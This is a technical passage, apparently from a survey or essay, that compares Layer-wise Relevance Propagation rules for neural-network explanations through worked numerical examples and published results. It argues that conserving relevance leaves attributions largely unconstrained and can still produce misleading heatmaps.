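The denominator gⱼ is the sum of the gamma rule's numerators plus bⱼ + γbⱼ⁺. The terms zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the sums of the positive and negative contributions, each including the bias if it has that sign. In the last row, qᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻, where lᵢ and hᵢ are the lowest and highest values that input i can take. The last three rules conserve relevance whatever the bias, because their formulas leave it out.

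### Net and gross relevance

As an example, we use a neuron with no bias and two inputs, a₁ = 2 with weight 3 and a₂ = 4 with weight −1. The inputs contribute 6 and −4, so the neuron's value is 2. We assume its relevance is also 2. For the bounded-input rule, we assume both inputs can range from 0 to 5. The *net* relevance that the neuron passes on is the sum of its two messages, and the *gross* relevance is the sum of their absolute values.

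| Rule | a₁ (contributes 6) | a₂ (contributes −4) | Net | Gross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −4 | 2 | 10 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Positive-only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Squared-weight | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bounded-input | 1.71 | 0.29 | 2 | 2 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 5 |

All the rules except epsilon conserve relevance here, but they distribute it very differently. The basic rule assigns a large amount of positive relevance and almost as much negative relevance. The positive-only rule assigns a small amount of positive relevance and no negative relevance. The flat rule assigns equal positive relevance to two inputs, although one of them lowered the neuron's activation. Conservation fixes the net relevance at 2, but the gross relevance (the sum of absolute values) can be anything from 2 upward.

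The epsilon rule does not conserve relevance, but it is the only one that keeps the basic rule's ratio of 3 to −2 between the inputs. Removing a₁ lowers the neuron's value from 2 to 0, and removing a₂ raises it from 2 to 6, so the leave-one-out scores are 2 and −4. None of the rows matches these scores.

### Rules that favour positive contributions

The gamma rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before it divides the relevance. With γ = 1, contributions of 6 and −4 become 12 and −4, which sum to 8, so the inputs receive 12/8 and −4/8 of the relevance. With γ = 0 the rule is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, part of the manual for an LRP software package, gives 0.25 as the default. In this example, that value would divide a relevance of 2 into 4.29 and −2.29.

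A larger γ also reduces the leakage from a negative bias. If the contributions are 6 and −3 and the bias is −1, the neuron's value is again 2. If its relevance is also 2, the basic rule passes on 3, while the gamma rule with γ = 1 passes on 2.25. The bias affects the neuron's value as much as before, but boosting the positive weights makes the bias a smaller share of the total used to distribute relevance.

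The rule boosts positive weights, but a positive weight gives a negative contribution when its input is negative. Suppose the 6 comes from an input of −2 with weight −3, and the −4 from an input of −4 with weight 1. With γ = 1, the contributions count as 6 and −8, which sum to −2, so a relevance of 2 is split into messages of −6 and 8. The messages still sum to 2, but both have the wrong sign. This problem cannot arise from hidden layers after a ReLU, because their activations are never negative. Normalized pixels can be negative, and Samek and colleagues recommend other rules for the input layer.

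The alpha-beta rule distributes α times a neuron's relevance among the inputs with positive contributions and −β times that relevance among those with negative contributions. Bach and colleagues introduced it as a stabilizing method "that does not leak relevance", although their formula for the total contains bias terms. It is more stable than the basic rule because it never divides by a small difference between large numbers. If both kinds of contribution are present, the gross relevance leaving a neuron is at most α + β times the relevance it received, whereas the basic rule has no such limit.

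Papers use two sign conventions for α and β. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign between the two terms and required α + β = 1, so the setting in the table above is α = 2, β = −1. By December of the same year, Montavon and colleagues were using a minus sign and α − β = 1, which makes the same setting α = 2, β = 1. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) and *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) still use the older convention.

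Putting α = 2, β = 1 into the older formula gives messages of 4 and 2, which sum to 6 instead of 2, so the mistake is easy to notice. But the older formula also permits α = β = ½, which Bach and colleagues use as an example and Nyiri and Gibaru include in their experiments. With these values, each input of the example neuron gets a relevance of +1. The sum is correct, but the input that lowered the neuron's activation is treated as if it had raised it.

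There are two edge cases in which the alpha-beta rule breaks conservation or reverses signs:

- If a neuron has only positive contributions and no negative bias, there is nothing to receive the −β share. With α = 2, contributions of 3 and 1 and a relevance of 4, the inputs get 6 and 2, twice the correct total, unless the software treats such neurons separately.
- If the neuron's value is negative, as the score of an unlikely class can be, all the signs flip. For contributions of 4 and −6 and a relevance of −2, the setting α = 2, β = 1 sends −4 to the supporting input and 2 to the opposing one. The sum is −2, as it should be. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that this can invert every relevance in the heatmap.

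The positive-only rule is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. If the output score is positive, no input receives negative relevance, so net and gross relevance are equal in every layer. However, the heatmap omits opposing evidence. If a neuron's positive contributions sum to 100 and its negative ones sum to −98, its value is 2, but the heatmap would look the same as if there were no negative contributions. The resulting maps also depend little on the network's upper layers, a related weakness covered in a later section.

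Montavon and colleagues prove that the positive-only rule conserves relevance in a network with one hidden layer, provided that inputs are non-negative and biases are zero or negative. The condition on biases matters for neurons without positive contributions. Such a neuron cannot become active if its bias is zero or negative, so it has no relevance to pass on. A positive bias can activate it. For example, contributions of −1 and −0.5 and a bias of 3 give a value of 1.5, but the positive-only rule has no input to which it can assign the neuron's relevance. If the denominator includes the bias, the bias absorbs all the relevance. Otherwise, the formula becomes 0/0.

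The same paper measured how far these rules depart from conservation. The network had one hidden layer and learned to output 100 if an image contained a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 and 0 otherwise. With α = 1, β = 0, the average gap between the score and the sum of pixel relevances was 0.0, and there was no negative relevance. With α = 2, β = 1, the average gap was only 1.3, but the negative relevance in each heatmap averaged −27.1. The two settings conserve relevance almost equally well, but only the second shows substantial evidence against the digit. The small gap fits the formula in the table, where a negative bias raises the total if β is positive and has no effect if β is zero.

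### Rules for the input layer

The squared-weight, flat and bounded-input rules are mainly for the first layer, where inputs may be negative. Montavon and colleagues derived the squared-weight rule for inputs that can take any value. It divides relevance using only the weights, so two neurons whose inputs make identical contributions can rank those inputs in opposite order. In the example, the weights 3 and −1 give a₁ nine times as much relevance as a₂. If instead a₁ = 6 has weight 1 and a₂ = 2 has weight −2, the contributions are still 6 and −4, but a₁ receives 0.4 and a₂ receives 1.6.

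The flat rule gives each of a neuron's n inputs 1/n of the neuron's relevance, regardless of weights and activations. These shares add up to the neuron's relevance, so the rule conserves the total exactly. In a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives every input, it would spread relevance evenly over all inputs and produce a blank heatmap, so Kohlbrenner and colleagues call it unsuitable there. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the image, so the rule preserves roughly where the relevance came from but not which pixels in the patch caused it. Samek and colleagues recommend it for highlighting those patches when the detail inside them isn't needed.

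The bounded-input rule measures each pixel's distance from the value in its range that would activate the neuron least, which is the lowest value if the weight is positive and the highest if it is negative. Each qᵢⱼ is this distance times the absolute value of the weight, so it cannot be negative. The rule is undefined only when every pixel with a nonzero weight is at its least activating value. If the bias is zero or less, the neuron is then inactive and has no relevance to distribute, but if the bias is positive, it may still have some.

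These three rules can assign relevance to an input whose value is zero, while the others cannot, because a zero input contributes nothing. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) supports giving zero inputs no relevance, arguing that a feature is intuitively relevant if the classifier reacts to it and it is actually present. That is plausible for an input that measures the presence of something, such as a word count. For pixels, zero may just mean black, or average grey after normalization. On a scale from 0 to 1, a black pixel with weight −3 has qᵢⱼ = 3 under the bounded-input rule, because a white pixel in its place would have lowered the neuron's sum by 3. Whether that counts as evidence depends on what the explanation is for, and the sum of the relevances is the same either way.

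In the digit experiment, the squared-weight and bounded-input rules both had an average conservation error of 0.0. Montavon and colleagues still describe both rules' heatmaps as blurred, with the squared-weight heatmaps imperfectly aligned with the digits and the bounded-input heatmaps complete and well aligned.

### Why so many rules conserve relevance

Montavon and colleagues derive several of these rules from a single formula. Take an active neuron and change its inputs along some direction v until its weighted sum, including the bias, falls to zero. Each input's share of the relevance is then its share of that fall:

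Rᵢ←ⱼ = vᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The shares add up to one for every direction v, as long as the denominator is not zero. Setting v to the inputs gives the basic rule without the bias in the denominator, and setting it to the weights gives the squared-weight rule. The positive-only rule changes only inputs with positive weights. The bounded-input rule moves every pixel toward the allowed value that most lowers the neuron's activation.

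In the example neuron, the basic rule corresponds to shrinking both inputs to zero, which removes a contribution of 6 from the first and −4 from the second. The positive-only rule corresponds to lowering a₁ from 2 to 4/3 and leaving a₂ unchanged, which removes 2 from the neuron's sum, all of it from a₁. Both decompositions correctly describe a way to reduce the neuron's sum to zero. One could therefore defend a particular rule by arguing that the direction in which it changes the inputs suits the data, but conservation cannot support that argument because it holds whichever direction is chosen.

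The epsilon rule fits this picture too, but it stops before the neuron's value reaches zero. Samek and colleagues show that it corresponds to shrinking all inputs to a fraction ε/(zⱼ + ε) of their values. With ε = 2, that fraction is one half, so the example neuron's value falls from 2 to 1. The rule distributes that difference of 1, and the missing relevance is the value of 1 that remains when the inputs are halved.

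### Conservation up to a factor

Nyiri and Gibaru propose a rule, Relative LRP, that avoids dividing by small numbers. It divides each contribution by the number of inputs Mⱼ instead of by the neuron's total:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Mⱼ) Rⱼ

This is the form for fully connected layers. The rule has no parameters to tune, and according to the paper it satisfies the conservation law "up to a multiplicative factor". When there is no bias, the messages from neuron j add up to (zⱼ/Mⱼ)Rⱼ. Since zⱼ differs from neuron to neuron, the factor does too, whereas a single factor for the whole layer would be harmless.

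The bias-free toy network from the beginning shows the effect. Its hidden neurons had values 4 and 1, and the basic rule gave its inputs relevances of 1 and 4. Relative LRP assigns relevances of 10 and 2.5 to the hidden neurons, and 8.75 and 12.5 to the inputs. Rescaled to sum to 5, as under the basic rule, the input relevances are 2.06 and 2.94, so the share of x₁ rises from 20% to 41%.

This happens because a neuron's activation now counts twice. The hidden neurons receive relevance in the ratio 4 to 1, which already reflects their activations, and then pass it on in the ratio 16 to 1. This could be a reasonable way to emphasize strongly active neurons, but it differs from the basic rule by more than a scale factor.

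In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) give a condition under which the scale doesn't matter. They treat relevance as a signed counterpart of probability, with a total of one. They prove that normalizing only at the end gives the same result as normalizing at every step if all neurons in a layer multiply their relevance by the same constant. Relative LRP generally violates this condition. Without it, "conserved up to a factor" is a very weak property for a single heatmap, since almost any map can be rescaled to the right total.

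The problem is visible in skip connections, which are shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Relevance flows back along two branches and has to be added where they meet. Nyiri and Gibaru found artifacts in the heatmaps when the two branches had different scales. They rescale each branch so that its total relevance is the same at both ends. This restores conservation across the block but, as they acknowledge, it also brings back division by a sum that may be small.

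Their experiments kept the most relevant pixels of each image, blackened the rest and measured the classifier's accuracy. On a modified set of handwritten digits, keeping the 5% of pixels with the largest absolute relevance gave over 98% accuracy in every category. Like other perturbation tests, this one supports only the ranking of the pixels.

### Mixing rules by layer

Early work applied one rule to the whole network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a later move toward *composite* strategies, which typically use the basic rule or the epsilon rule with a very small ε in the fully connected layers near the output, the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, and the flat or bounded-input rule at the input.

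Each rule has a weakness that matters more in some layers than in others. In a ReLU network the basic rule equals gradient times input, so its heatmaps are noisy in deep networks, where gradients fluctuate erratically between similar inputs (gradient shattering). Alpha-beta gives smoother maps, but if it is also used in the top layers, the maps for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph look much alike. Using the basic rule in the top layers keeps the maps for different classes distinct and handles negative scores correctly, and using alpha-beta in the many layers below limits the noise.

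Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this by measuring what fraction of a heatmap's positive relevance fell inside a box around the object. They first checked that covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background did. The table shows results for objects whose box filled at most a quarter of the image.

| Strategy | Pascal VOC (CaffeNet) | ImageNet (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|
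| Composite with α = 2 and flat input layer | 0.307 | 0.397 |
| Alpha-beta everywhere, α = 2 | 0.205 | 0.332 |
| Basic rule everywhere | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Relevance spread evenly over the image | 0.100 | 0.128 |

The composite does clearly better on small objects. Over all ImageNet objects, the best composite scored 0.714, but using the alpha-beta rule in every layer scored 0.706, higher than the other three composites, which scored between 0.690 and 0.693. These results only partly support the paper's claim that composites consistently outperform other methods.

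The measure in these comparisons is a ratio of positive relevances, so it excludes negative relevance and does not change when the whole map is rescaled. It therefore does not test conservation. A composite's total is also hard to interpret, because the flat rule at the input conserves the total it receives, which already includes the leakage from every layer above.

The best mixture of rules depends on the network. Samek and colleagues report that the positive-only rule tends not to be selective enough on typical image classifiers. But on a network that answers questions about pictures of geometric shapes, using that rule throughout the image-processing part scored better in quantitative tests than using a composite. They suggest trying different combinations wherever the task has an objective measure of explanation quality.

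### Epsilon as a noise filter

Samek and colleagues state that some rules, including epsilon, lose relevance by design to improve the signal-to-noise ratio. An example shows why someone might accept this loss. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 50 and −49.9, which sum to 0.1, and has a relevance of 0.1. The basic rule sends messages of 50 and −49.9, while the epsilon rule with ε = 1 shrinks them to about 4.55 and −4.54. Net relevance, the sum of the messages, falls by only 0.09. Gross relevance, the sum of their absolute values, falls by about 91, but nearly all of that came from two large messages that cancelled each other.

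With ε = 1, a neuron with a single contribution of 10 and a relevance of 10 passes on 9.09 and loses 0.91, ten times as much net relevance as the noisy neuron lost. Most of the conservation error can come from neurons that the filter barely affects, so the size of the error does not reliably indicate how much noise the filter removed.

The filter only works if ε is comparable to the neurons' values. Julia-XAI's default of 0.000001 does little more than prevent division by zero. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also kept ε far below 1. Using the epsilon rule throughout the network then gave the same results as the basic rule, so they left it out of their comparison. The advantage of composites in that study therefore can't have come from epsilon's filtering. Montavon and colleagues set ε to 10 in the digit network, and the sum of the relevances differed from the score by 32.0 on average.

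A large ε can also remove signal, because the filter depends on a neuron's value and not on how much the neuron affects the output. Suppose two hidden neurons have values of 0.1 and 10 and weights of 100 and 1 to the output, so that each adds 10 to the score. With ε = 1, the heatmap would show the second neuron's inputs as ten times as important as the first's, although both neurons contribute equally to the score.

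## Attributions that add up and still mislead

Bach and colleagues warn that a decomposition can conserve relevance without being meaningful. Their counterexample uses a linear classifier, which adds up one contribution per input plus a bias.

Suppose the bias is zero and two inputs contribute 5 and −3, so f(x) = 2. One way to conserve the score is to share it out by the absolute size of each contribution:

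R₁ = 2 · 5/(5 + 3) = 1.25

R₂ = 2 · 3/(5 + 3) = 0.75

The relevances sum to 2, as conservation requires. But the second input lowered the score by 3, and the heatmap shows it as evidence for the class. Under this rule, every input's relevance has the same sign as the score, so no heatmap can show conflicting evidence.

The ranking can be wrong too. With contributions of 4, −5 and 3, the score is again 2, and the shares are 0.67, 0.83 and 0.5. The second input ranks highest even though it is the only one that counts against the class, and removing it would raise the score from 2 to 7.

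Bach and colleagues contrast this with a decomposition they find more plausible, in which each input receives its own contribution plus an equal share of the bias. Without a bias, the inputs receive 5 and −3, which are also their leave-one-out scores. With a large bias, however, the opposing input again appears as support. If the bias is 8, for example, the score is 10 and the inputs receive 9 and 1.

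### How much freedom conservation leaves

An attribution assigns one score to each of n inputs. Global conservation is a single equation, so it leaves n − 1 of the scores free. VGG-16, for example, takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values, so conservation leaves 150,527 scores free.

Local conservation imposes one equation per neuron, but it also introduces many more unknowns. When k neurons pass relevance to m neurons below, there are km messages and only k equations, so k(m − 1) messages remain free. Between two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons each, 16,773,120 of the 16,777,216 messages are free.

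The extra equations may not restrict the final heatmap at all. Take a network whose first hidden layer is fully connected, and choose any target map T whose values sum to f(x), with f(x) not zero. Let every neuron j in that layer send input i the message

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · Tᵢ / f(x)

The values Tᵢ sum to f(x), so the messages from neuron j sum to Rⱼ and local conservation holds. The relevances Rⱼ also sum to f(x), so input i receives exactly Tᵢ. The hidden neurons in the earlier bias-free toy network had relevances of 4 and 1. To produce the absurd map (−95, 100), the first neuron sends −76 and 80 to the two inputs, and the second sends −19 and 20. Every neuron conserves its relevance, and the input relevances still sum to 5.

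This recipe doesn't work directly in a convolutional network, because a neuron can only send relevance to its own patch of the image. But a neuron can send t more to one pixel of its patch and t less to another without changing its total. Because patches overlap, a chain of such shifts can move relevance across the whole image. Forbidding negative messages would block these shifts and keep each neuron's relevance inside the region it responds to, but conservation alone would not impose this restriction.

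### Rescaling a map to the right total

Multiplying a map by f(x) divided by the map's sum makes its values add up to f(x). A positive factor doesn't change how informative the map is. When the map's sum and the score have opposite signs, the factor is negative and reverses the sign of every value. For a score of 5, the map (2, −3) becomes (−10, 15). A sum close to zero makes the values very large, so for the same score, (2, −1.99) becomes (1000, −995). Only a map that sums to exactly zero can't be rescaled this way, but adding f(x)/n to each of its n values also gives it the right total.

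Montavon and colleagues' definition of a consistent heatmap rules out maps like (1000, −995) because it also excludes negative values. But it still allows the evenly spread map and, as they point out, one that gives the whole score to the first pixel and zero to all others. Both maps depend on the image only through f(x), so two images with the same score get the same heatmap, whatever they show.

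Rescaling produces less obvious cases. Sensitivity analysis, an older method, scores each input by the squared derivative of the output. Montavon and colleagues describe its maps as positive but not conservative, and say that only the relative sizes of their values are meaningful. For f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ at the point (6, 1), the output is 8 and the inputs contribute 6 and 2. The squared derivatives are 1 and 4. Multiplying them by 8/5 gives 1.6 and 6.4, which are both positive and sum to 8. The rescaled map is consistent at this point, but it ranks the inputs in the wrong order.

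Banning negative values can exclude the better map. In the example with contributions of 5 and −3, the misleading attribution (1.25, 0.75) counts as consistent, but the attribution (5, −3) does not. Montavon and colleagues developed the definition for functions whose output is never negative, and they state that it assumes a model without contradictory evidence. When a model does weigh evidence for and against a class, the definition favours maps that don't show the conflict.

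### One product with two explanations

The examples so far used attributions that nobody would recommend. The next one uses a rule from a widely used version of LRP.

The rules in the previous section divide a sum's relevance among its terms. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also multiply activations by each other, and a product has no separate terms to divide relevance among. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended LRP to these operations. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), its rule gives each of the two factors half of the product's relevance. For a product ab, multiplying each factor by the product's derivative with respect to that factor gives ab both times. These add up to 2ab, so halving each restores the total to ab.

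*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to y = x₁x₂x₃ at the point (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network can compute the product in two steps, starting with either x₁x₂ or x₂x₃. If it starts with x₁x₂, x₃ receives 12 in the first backward step, and x₁ and x₂ split the other 12. If it starts with x₂x₃, x₁ receives 12, and x₂ and x₃ split the rest.

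| Attribution | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Both LRP attributions conserve relevance at every step, but one ranks x₁ above x₃ and the other ranks x₃ above x₁. Only the position of the brackets determines which input receives the 12, so any three numbers whose product is 24 would get the same relevances. The imbalance grows with the number of factors. If a network multiplies ten factors from left to right, the last one receives half the relevance, and the first two receive 1/512 each.

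Here LRP violates what Sundararajan and colleagues call *implementation invariance*, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same attribution. Different attributions seem reasonable for a researcher who studies a network's internal steps, since LRP can be understood as explaining a computation and the two networks compute the function differently. This defense is less convincing for a user who asks which input mattered, because both networks respond identically to every possible change of the inputs.

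You et al. then looked for the same effect in a trained model. Attention, the central operation of a Transformer, computes three matrices from its input, called queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V), and multiplies them. Standard attention applies a softmax after the first multiplication, which fixes the order. Without the softmax, (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal, so either order works. The experiment used two networks without the softmax, which had the same weights but multiplied the matrices in different orders. They were trained on 14 × 14 pixel images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and reached 85% accuracy.

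The two networks compute the same function, but their LRP maps had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other. The maps' correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.07 for one order and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients gave both networks identical maps, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores. An attribution can therefore be implementation invariant and still disagree with the effect of removing pixels.

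The 0.79 is a firmer result than the correlations with leave-one-out, because it doesn't depend on choosing a reference for what a correct map looks like. The correlations are harder to interpret, partly because neighbouring pixels of a digit often carry the same information. You et al. also normalize every map to sum to one before comparing them. If this means dividing by the sum, any map with a negative total has all its signs reversed, and leave-one-out scores can have a negative total. An average correlation near zero could then hide strong correlations of both signs.

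The experiment also provides little evidence of how often this problem occurs in practice. In standard attention, the softmax prevents moving the brackets, and You and colleagues only suggest that implementation invariance may be violated there as well. The equal split is still arbitrary in standard Transformers, because giving 30% to one factor and 70% to the other would also conserve relevance.

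### Effects that do not add up to the output

Leave-one-out scores need not sum to the output, as in the earlier example of a product of two inputs. With three factors the sum overshoots further. Removing any one of them reduces the output from 24 to 0, so each factor scores 24 and the scores sum to 72.

The maximum of two inputs behaves in the opposite way. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), the output is 1 and stays 1 when either input is set to zero, so both leave-one-out scores and their sum are 0. LRP has to distribute a relevance of 1 and usually sends it all to the larger input. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, point out that a tie gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which input the software picks. Both maps conserve the output, but each gives all the credit to an input whose removal alone would not change it. The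 leave-one-out scores, in turn, don't show that removing both inputs would lower the output to 0.

Ties like this can be common in image classifiers, which take the maximum over thousands of small windows. Gibaru and Nyiri added tiny random noise to 40 photographs and found that it typically changed which value was largest in 2,785 windows of VGG-16. The heatmaps changed by only about 0.1% or less for most rules and 1.5% for the basic rule. So the choice at a tie can reverse an explanation in a two-input example, but it seems to have little effect on a whole heatmap.

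Overcounting and undercounting can also cancel. The function x₁x₂ + max(x₃, x₄) has the value 2 when all four inputs are 1. Its leave-one-out scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which sum to the correct total of 2 even though they count the product twice and omit the maximum.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) says it is trivial to see that occlusion, another name for removing inputs and measuring the change, does not satisfy completeness. This matters when dividing up a price, as in the insurance example. But someone who wants to know what would happen without a given input needs the leave-one-out score, and rescaling each score in the product example from 24 to 8 would give the wrong answer to that question.

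Attribution methods that produce the correct total can still divide it differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, discuss min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with an all-zero baseline. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs on one at a time, averages each input's effect over all possible orders, and assigns ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". The leave-one-out scores are 1 and 1, since removing either input reduces the output to 0.

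### Adding further constraints

A defender of LRP can fairly reply that conservation was never supposed to work alone. Achtibat and colleagues count every conserving decomposition as a possible solution, but add that a faithful one should approximate the original function as closely as possible. The strength of this reply depends on how many conserving decompositions the additional constraints exclude.

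Bach and colleagues suggest an ordering constraint, under which a larger positive contribution never receives a smaller share of relevance. This constraint excludes little. Sharing by absolute size, the counterexample that showed the need for the constraint, satisfies it because a larger positive contribution also has a larger absolute size. The flat rule satisfies it too, since equal shares never reverse an order. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint does not determine the exact relevance values.

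A **sign constraint** does better. Bach and colleagues want positive relevance to stand for positive contributions and negative relevance for negative ones. Applied at every neuron with positive relevance, this excludes both sharing by absolute size and the flat rule. For contributions of 5 and −3 and a relevance of 2, the remaining solutions are

(2 + t, −t) for any t ≥ 0

The positive-only rule corresponds to t = 0, the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 to t = 2, and the basic rule to t = 3, but setting t = 1,000,000 also conserves relevance.

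All of these constraints together still permit a badly misleading map. Take a network with two identical hidden neurons, h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and the output y = x₁ + h₁ − h₂. The hidden neurons cancel, so y always equals x₁ and x₂ has no effect whatsoever. At the point (2, 18), the output is 2, and the three terms contribute 2, 18 and −18. The positive-only rule divides the relevance of 2 between the two positive terms in the ratio 2 to 18:

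| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Basic | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The positive-only map conserves relevance at every neuron, contains no negative values and satisfies both the ordering and the sign constraint. It also gives 90% of the relevance to an input that the function ignores. Sarpong and Commey note in general terms that some LRP rules can give relevance to an input that does not affect the output. Exact duplicates are contrived, but large contributions that nearly cancel cause the same distortion to a lesser degree.

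The strictest option is **exact proportionality**, where each message is a fixed multiple of the input's contribution, Rᵢ←ⱼ = cⱼzᵢⱼ. Without a bias, conservation then requires cⱼ = Rⱼ/zⱼ, which leaves only the basic rule. Conservation therefore sets the scale of the messages, but their proportions come from the proportionality constraint. These proportions match the leave-one-out scores at a single linear neuron, but may not with a ReLU in between, as the first toy network showed. Proportionality also doesn't specify how to divide relevance among the inputs to a product like x₁x₂x₃, so that case needed a separate convention.

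Deep Taylor decomposition was an attempt to justify the proportions in which LRP divides relevance among a neuron's inputs, instead of just choosing them. It is the theory behind the single formula from which Montavon and colleagues derive several rules. A neuron's *root point* is the point at which the changed inputs bring its sum to zero. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examined how far the theory narrows the choice of proportions and concluded that there is no principled way to pick the root points.

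Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points stay fixed under small changes to a layer's input, the relevance has the form of gradient times input, with the input measured from its root point. If the root points move with the input, their derivatives also enter the formula. The theory puts no limit on those derivatives, so they argue that it can justify any explanation. They also tested whether the root points of four common rules meet the theory's condition that the network behaves linearly between the input and the root point. In a small random network, every rule produced some root points that violated this condition.

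This criticism is about how well the theory justifies a rule. A published rule such as positive-only still produces one definite map, which may be good for other reasons. But the rule's derivation from deep Taylor decomposition supports it less than it seems to.

In a newer derivation, Gibaru and Nyiri prove that, of all the ways to pass relevance backward that conserve it at every hidden neuron, exactly one copies the proportions of a given *reference*, a set of numbers taken from the forward pass. Using all contributions as the reference gives the basic rule, and using only the positive ones gives the positive-only rule. The theorem describes the rules neatly, but it replaces the choice of a rule with the choice of a reference. Gibaru and Nyiri say that the theorem neither selects a reference nor guarantees a faithful result.

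Their measurements on VGG-16 show how much that choice matters. They treated the biases as extra inputs, so that pixels and biases together should account for the full score. To test faithfulness, they blurred 16 × 16 pixel patches in 200 photographs, once starting with the most relevant patch and once with the least relevant. The faithfulness score is the area between the two resulting curves, and higher is better. Sinkhorn propagation, a new rule from the same paper, stays as close as possible to the whole pattern of positive contributions.

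| Rule | Largest relative conservation error | Faithfulness score | Bias share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.0000009 | 0.053 | 92% |
| Positive-only | 0.0000002 | 0.431 | 16% |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.0000006 | 0.431 | 32% |
| Sinkhorn | 0.0000003 | 0.329 | 9% |
| Random map | not applicable | −0.001 | not applicable |

All four rules in this comparison conserve total relevance up to rounding error, yet their faithfulness scores differ by a factor of eight. The alpha-beta rule used here is a repaired version that also conserves relevance at neurons whose contributions all have the same sign. The basic rule, the only one that satisfies exact proportionality, scores barely better than a random map. Gibaru and Nyiri attribute this to the rapidly alternating signs in its maps, which largely cancel within a patch, so larger patches may put it at a particular disadvantage.

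They also compared each rule's maps for the network's two highest-scoring classes on 50 photographs. For every rule except the basic one, the two maps ranked the pixels almost identically, with a rank correlation that rounds to 1.00. The basic rule's correlation was 0.76. So the rules that did best in the perturbation test revealed almost nothing about why the network scored one class above the other, even though they conserve the score of whichever class they explain.

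The ranking of the rules also depends on the network. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image classifier whose hidden values can be negative, the basic rule scored 0.216, the same as a repaired version of the positive-only rule. A rule that sets α and β separately for each neuron, according to how active it is, did best with 0.249. All three conserve the output, so nobody could have used the conservation check to choose between them on either network.

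## What theorems say about attributions that sum to the output

The examples so far show that an attribution can add up to the score and still mislead. They don't show whether particular rules cause this problem or whether it is unavoidable for any attribution that adds up to the score. Several theorems are relevant to this question, but few are about LRP specifically, and their assumptions fit some of its rules but not others.

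### One number for each input

Ancona and colleagues extend completeness to a family of conditions called *Sensitivity-n*. An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set A of n inputs, the attributions in the set add up to the effect of removing the whole set:

Σ Rᵢ (over all i in A) = f(x) − f(x with every input in A set to 0)

Sensitivity-1 requires each input's attribution to equal its leave-one-out score. For a network with N inputs, Sensitivity-N applies only to the full set of inputs and is equivalent to completeness with an all-zero baseline.

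The earlier example of x₁x₂ at (1, 1) shows why these conditions conflict. Both leave-one-out scores are 1, so Sensitivity-1 requires R₁ = R₂ = 1. Removing both inputs also lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires R₁ + R₂ = 1. No attribution method can satisfy both conditions here.

Completeness is the weakest condition in the family. If n is smaller than N, swapping a member i of the set for an input j outside it changes the removal effect by an amount that fixes Rᵢ − Rⱼ. This works for every pair, so at most one attribution can satisfy the condition. When n = N, no input is left to swap in, and N − 1 of the relevance values remain free. A network with ten inputs has 1,023 removal effects, one for each nonempty set of inputs, and completeness only requires the attribution to match the effect of removing all ten.

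Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT and leave-one-out scores all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all five agree. Their proof assumes that every nonlinear model has two inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. This is not quite right, because the function x₁² + x₂² is nonlinear but its leave-one-out scores satisfy every Sensitivity-n. The theorem still holds, because gradient times input doubles both terms of that function and so fails Sensitivity-n. A single attribution method can satisfy every Sensitivity-n only if removing any set of inputs has the same effect as the sum of their leave-one-out scores.

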